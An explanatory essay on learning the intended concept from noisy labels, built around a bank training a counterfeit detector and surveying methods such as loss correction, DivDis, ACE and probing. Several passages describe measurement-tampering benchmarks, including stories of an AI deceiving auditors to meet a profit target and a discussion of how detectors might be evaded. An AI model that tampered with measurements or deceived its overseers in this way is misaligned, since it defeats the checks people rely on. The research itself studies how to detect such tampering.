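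Labels based on how an example was produced can also be wrong if the process doesn't work as its designers expect. For a dataset of correct and faulty programs, Roger and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write solutions to simple problems and labeled them correct. They estimated that fewer than 5% of these solutions were wrong.

### Better labelling conditions

The bank could instead help its labellers recognise fakes by giving them more time, an ultraviolet lamp or expert advice. Skill and equipment matter. Cashiers caught more counterfeits than consumers did, and wildlife specialists found errors in ImageNet that the original checkers had missed.

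More time and rest probably help most with errors that vary from one occasion to the next. Chew and colleagues estimated this variation for 500 sentence pairs, where four people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Of the variation that their model assigned to items, labellers and occasions, about 80% came from the items and only 7% from the occasions. They counted a label as an error when it differed from the consensus, so they would have missed any error that everybody shared.

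A lamp is more promising because it changes what the labellers can see. Suppose it exposes eight of the ten convincing fakes, so that only two are still labelled "real". If those two look like the other eight in the classifier's scans, "fake" is the most common label for such notes, and the classifier will learn to reject all ten. If the scans show a difference, it can learn "genuine or good enough to pass the lamp". The candidate concepts now disagree on 2% of notes instead of 10%, but that 2% consists of the best fakes.

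The scanner may also fail to record what the lamp reveals. The labels would then be right, but the classifier could not predict them, so the bank would have to scan the notes under the lamp too. No choice of equipment guarantees correct labels, for much the same reason that Stampe's normal conditions did not determine what a symbol means.

### A small trusted set

Laboratory tests are usually too expensive to run on every note, so the bank might obtain trusted labels for a small sample and keep the cashiers' labels for the rest. Im and Grigas concluded from their impossibility result that learning when label errors depend on the input may require some clean examples like these or further assumptions.

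In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two sets. They first train one network to predict the untrusted labels, then average its predictions over the trusted items in each class to estimate a transition matrix. They then train a second network on both sets, using the ordinary loss for trusted labels and a loss corrected with the matrix for untrusted ones.

The bank would get the right matrix, in which a fake has a 25% chance of the label "real", from a random sample of laboratory-tested notes. But loss correction with this matrix left the disjunctive concept ahead by 10 mistakes per 100 notes. Any improvement therefore has to come from the few trusted labels themselves. Suppose the bank has 10,000 notes with cashiers' labels and 100 with laboratory labels, both sets chosen at random.

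| Mistakes on | Intended concept | Disjunctive concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cashiers' labels | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 laboratory labels | 0 | 10 |

The intended concept would have the lower loss only if each laboratory label counted more than 100 times as much as a cashier's label. With such large weights, a flexible network might memorise the 100 trusted notes. A common alternative is to train on the cashiers' labels first, so that the network learns what banknotes look like, then retrain all or part of it on the trusted labels alone. Patrini and colleagues did something similar on Clothing1M, where further training on 50,000 curated labels helped far more than the matrix had.

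None of this works if the trusted set leaves out the cases where the candidate concepts disagree. A thousand laboratory labels on new genuine notes and crude fakes would be accurate, but the cashiers labeled those notes correctly too. Such a set can even be misleading. In another of Roger and colleagues' datasets, a model reads stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit, and in some of them the AI deceives the auditors instead. The trusted stories contain no successful deception. Probes trained on the trusted stories and tested on the others tended to rank the fake successes above the real ones.

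### Labellers and instruments with different blind spots

Adding labellers who share a blind spot never satisfies Kruskal's condition, but even one labeller who can see the difference adds information. The bank doesn't need every labeller to label every note. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, record who labelled which items and train a separate model of each labeller. They use these models to predict how each labeller would have labelled every item, combine the predictions into one label per item, and train a final classifier with a noisy-label method.

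They tested this on simulated labellers. For handwritten digits, the labellers were ten networks, each trained on only 200 images, that got about 7.6% of labels wrong. Some were saboteurs, which always gave the class they ranked second most likely. The procedure still worked with large amounts of sabotage, which made DivideMix and two other methods fail.

Convincing fakes are harder because honest labellers mislabel them. Suppose five cashiers each label a fifth of 10,000 notes, and only one of them has a lamp. A good model of her labelling would reject the convincing fakes throughout the dataset, but models of the other four would accept them, and a majority vote would label them "real". It would be better to send the notes on which the models disagree to the laboratory.

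Several instruments can play the same role as several labellers, as they do in the benchmarks designed by Roger and colleagues. They define measurement tampering as making several measurements look good without achieving the outcome they are supposed to track. In the diamond programs, the measurements are the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and a printed list of the vault's contents. A fake success is a case where every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part, in which some are wrong. The detectors are trained without the true outcomes for the untrusted part.

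| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Fake successes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 25,000 | 8% | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | Three checks of a company's profit | 3,825 | 13% | Probing for tampering did best |
| Text properties | Three properties of a revised text | 5,313 | 2% | Probing for tampering beat the simple methods |
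| Function correctness | Test cases for a program | 113,560 | 4.5% | No method beat the simple ones |

Probing for tampering relies on incomplete attempts, in which the measurements contradict each other. For example, a robber may replace a diamond with a rock that is as hard but forget to fake the shine. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. They hoped that complete tampering would resemble incomplete tampering inside the network. A bank could similarly train a detector on notes that pass only two of its three tests, then apply it to notes that pass all three.

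Roger and colleagues rated each detector by the chance that it ranks a real success above a fake one. The probe scored about 0.95 on the diamond programs and 0.86 on the stories. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the test and got 0.985 and 0.961, respectively. They suspect the difference comes from random starting points and the order of the data. To turn scores into decisions, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the apparent successes in the diamond data, one for the real ones and one for the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through and let through 3.8%.

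One of their other methods looks for apparent successes that seem unlike the trusted ones, since fakes may be stranger than real successes. Another removes from the network's internal activity whatever best predicts that all the measurements will be positive, then trains a probe on the trusted cases. This second method did better than probing for tampering when fakes were common relative to real successes.

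No method matched a probe trained on the true outcomes. The methods may have done poorly on the text and function datasets because inconsistent measurements there are not a sign that something nearly fooled all the tests. A program that passes some tests and fails others, for example, is usually just wrong. Signs of interference can also mislead, because they may come from an AI that protected the measurements against somebody else. Roger and colleagues also used fixed datasets, so nothing in their experiments was trying to evade the detectors.

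### Leaving out doubtful labels

If the bank can't find out which of its doubtful notes are genuine, it can leave them out. Removing all ten convincing fakes removes the ten mistakes counted against the intended concept. That concept then ties with its rival, and a helpful inductive bias can break the tie. The notes labeled "fake" can stay, because in this example those labels are always right. Only the "real" labels are doubtful, and the bank can replace the notes that carry them with notes straight from the printing works.

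Roger and colleagues tried the equivalent on the diamond programs. They trained a model on the trusted programs and on untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement, leaving out every untrusted program that looked successful. The model scored 0.90 without training on any fake successes, so its inductive bias resolved the tie between the candidate concepts fairly well. In a more elaborate version, the model still learned to predict the individual measurements on the omitted programs. That version scored 0.89 on the diamond programs but did poorly on the stories.

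It is hard to know which examples to leave out. If the bank misses one of the ten convincing fakes, the intended concept still makes one more mistake on the labels than its rival, and in a large dataset those mistakes add up. But if the bank discards every note that looks slightly odd, it also loses its worn genuine notes, and the remaining data won't show that a worn note should be accepted.

A detector could help choose which items to examine. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a model's internal activity to flag items that differ from its trusted training examples, so that people can investigate or discard them. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

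### Changing one property at a time

In most collections of banknotes, being genuine and looking genuine go together. An experimenter can separate them by changing one and keeping the other fixed. For example, washing and creasing a genuine note changes only its appearance, and carefully copying a clean note produces a counterfeit that looks nearly the same.

| Note | "Genuine" | "Genuine or convincingly faked" | "Looks genuine" |
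|---|---|---|---|
| Clean genuine note | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Genuine note, artificially worn | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Convincing fake | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Crude fake | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The bank needs worn genuine notes to distinguish the two wrong concepts from each other, and convincing fakes to distinguish either of them from the right one. The fakes should look the same as genuine notes to the cashiers but different to the scanner, because no classifier could learn to treat a fake and a genuine note differently if their scans were identical.

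Engineers can also use altered images to examine a classifier they have already trained. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) describes a method that alters an image until one classifier's output changes, then checks whether a different classifier's output changes too. If altering a banknote image so that a wear detector labels it "worn" also makes the main classifier reject it, the main classifier probably relies on wear. The test works only for properties that somebody has thought of and for which a classifier exists.

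Training on altered examples does not always remove the unwanted dependence either. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) reports experiments in which classifiers trained on examples that varied an irrelevant attribute sometimes still used it. So the bank would need to test the finished classifier on new pairs of notes.

Another kind of experiment changes what the labellers know. Suppose a cashier has labelled a convincing fake "real", and the bank shows her the laboratory report and asks whether she would keep the label. She will withdraw it if the original question was whether the note is genuine, but keep it if the question was whether other cashiers would accept the note. Her answer therefore distinguishes the bank's project from the retailer's, although the two have identical labels. A few such answers may establish what the labels were supposed to mean. They don't identify the other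 fakes in the dataset, because the bank needs a laboratory report before it can ask about a note.

Asking people to think again without giving them new facts is probably less useful. The annotators in the sentence-pair dataset wrote an explanation for each label, and two months later they judged the labels and explanations again without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for the others. But the odds of annotators rejecting their own labels were about a third lower for ambiguous items. The first figure is partly circular, since the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. Even so, people often seem to stand by labels that others disagree with.

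### Asking where classifiers disagree

A program that is supposed to add two numbers will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 even if it only doubles the first number. It would also pass 3 + 3 = 6, but it would fail 1 + 2 = 3 because it would return 2. The bank can likewise look for a note on which the candidate concepts disagree and get a trusted label for it.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a training method called DivDis. They describe a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest. A classifier can do well on these images by looking for the drain, and then fail on patients who have not yet had treatment. DivDis looks for several classifiers that fit the training labels in different ways:

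1. Collect labelled training items, along with unlabelled items from the setting where the classifier will be used.
2. Train a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which has to match the training labels.
3. At the same time, make the heads' answers on the unlabelled items as independent of each other as possible.
4. Obtain correct labels for the few unlabelled items on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

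In one test, every water bird in the training pictures was on a water background and every land bird was on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the worst results. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained in the ordinary way. Choosing the better network of the ordinary pair, as DivDis does with its own networks, raised accuracy only to 36.0%, because a query can pick out the intended concept only if one of the candidates has already learned it, and neither ordinary network had learned to ignore the background.

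Very few labels are needed if the right examples are queried. On pictures of birds and faces, DivDis with four extra labels did better than two other methods with 128. In another test, each picture showed a handwritten digit beside a vehicle, and either one predicted the label. A single extra label was enough to find the head that used the vehicle. Lee and colleagues could also tell the two heads apart without any new label, by displaying which part of the picture each used. A bank could do the same if one head used the watermark and another used the portrait.

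The disjunction problem is hard for DivDis because one concept contains the other. Every genuine note is also "genuine or convincingly faked", so the share of notes that belong to both concepts is the share that are genuine, or 0.6. If the concepts were independent, that share would be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. They can't be independent unless one of them applies to every note or to none. The method therefore pushes the heads away from the pair of concepts that the bank wants to compare. "Genuine" and "looks genuine" can be independent, but only if the unlabelled notes include genuine ones that look fake.

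Daniels and colleagues developed a method, ACE, that doesn't require independence. The user specifies a minimum share of unlabelled items on which the concepts disagree. ACE then finds the items on which two classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. When the true share was 10%, as in the banknote example, ACE with a minimum of 10% outperformed DivDis and another earlier method. A minimum of 50% worked badly in that case, so the bank would need a rough idea of how common convincing fakes are. The classifiers can also be trained to disagree in only one direction. Daniels and colleagues did this for the measurement-tampering data, and it would suit the banknotes too, because the intended concept is always the one that rejects the disputed note.

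On the diamond programs, ACE came within 0.01 of probing for tampering, although it used none of the untrusted measurements. It did worse on the stories but still clearly beat the simple methods. DivDis also beat the simple methods on both datasets, so its independence assumption weakens it but doesn't make it useless.

These methods normally assume that both concepts fit the training labels. If the set contains convincing fakes labelled "real", a head that learns "genuine" has to contradict those labels, so the bank should remove as many of these fakes as it can. One result suggests that it may not have to find them all. Daniels and colleagues also used the original bird pictures, in which some birds appear on the "wrong" background. If the background is the intended concept, those pictures are mislabelled, just as the convincing fakes are. With a minimum of 50%, one of ACE's two classifiers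 still identified the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training. With a minimum of 10%, the accuracy fell to 74.0%. The researchers used correct test labels to decide which classifier had learned which concept.

Two classifiers may also disagree about something irrelevant, such as the exact shade of the portrait, and a trusted label on such a note would be wasted. Sending the query to the cashiers would be a worse mistake, because they would call the convincing fake "real" and the bank would keep the wrong classifier on what appeared to be good evidence.

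### What an audit costs

Trusted labels are expensive, so it matters how many the bank needs before it sees its first convincing fake. If these fakes are a share f of all notes, a random sample of n notes contains none of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n has to be at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − f), which is about 3/f when f is small.

| Share of convincing fakes | Random notes to test |
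|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 14 per million | About 214,000 |

The last row uses the rate at which the European Central Bank finds counterfeits of every quality, so finding convincing ones would probably take longer. Testing only notes labeled "real" reduces the number of tests needed. In the banknote example, 10 of the 70 notes with that label are fakes, so 20 tests are enough instead of 29.

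A clean audit can also miss many wrong labels. If the laboratory tests 1,000 random notes and finds no errors, convincing fakes could still make up 0.3% of the total, or 3,000 wrong labels in a million notes.

Targeting the audit reduces the number of tests far more. Suppose a detector flags 99% of convincing fakes and 1% of all other notes. If convincing fakes are 0.1% of the total, they make up only about 9% of the flagged notes, but testing flagged notes still reduces the number of tests needed from 2,995 to 32. If two classifiers represent exactly the two candidate concepts, one trusted label on a note where they differ decides between the concepts. With 20 candidates, at least five labels are needed, since each label can at best eliminate half of them.

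Jain and colleagues' influence method can also use one confirmed error to find others, and it works better on small units. In the test with an artificial marker in news stories, the most influential single word was always next to a marker, but the most influential story contained one only 26.3% of the time. A bank that used this method should therefore trace individual notes rather than whole batches.

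### Fakes that no available test can expose

All these designs require someone to correctly label at least a few of the notes that separate the candidate concepts. If a counterfeiter's notes pass every laboratory test, random audits and targeted queries will both count them as genuine, and labellers will have no reason to withdraw their labels. Roger and colleagues left fake successes out of their trusted data partly because any extra measurement used to label them might also record them as real.

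Their best method depends on failed attempts, and a counterfeiter who tests his notes in private may never circulate a failed one. The bank's own fakes would still be labeled correctly, because their labels come from the bank's records. A classifier trained on those fakes might also catch the counterfeiter's notes, but nobody could measure how often it did.

Correct labels don't help if the scans of the fakes are identical to those of genuine notes. In the original example, 60 of the 70 notes that looked the same would be genuine, so the best rule would be to accept all 70 and get 10% of all notes wrong. Only information from outside the scan could improve on this, and even that may not identify the fakes. For instance, if two notes have the same serial number, at least one must be fake, but the number doesn't show which.
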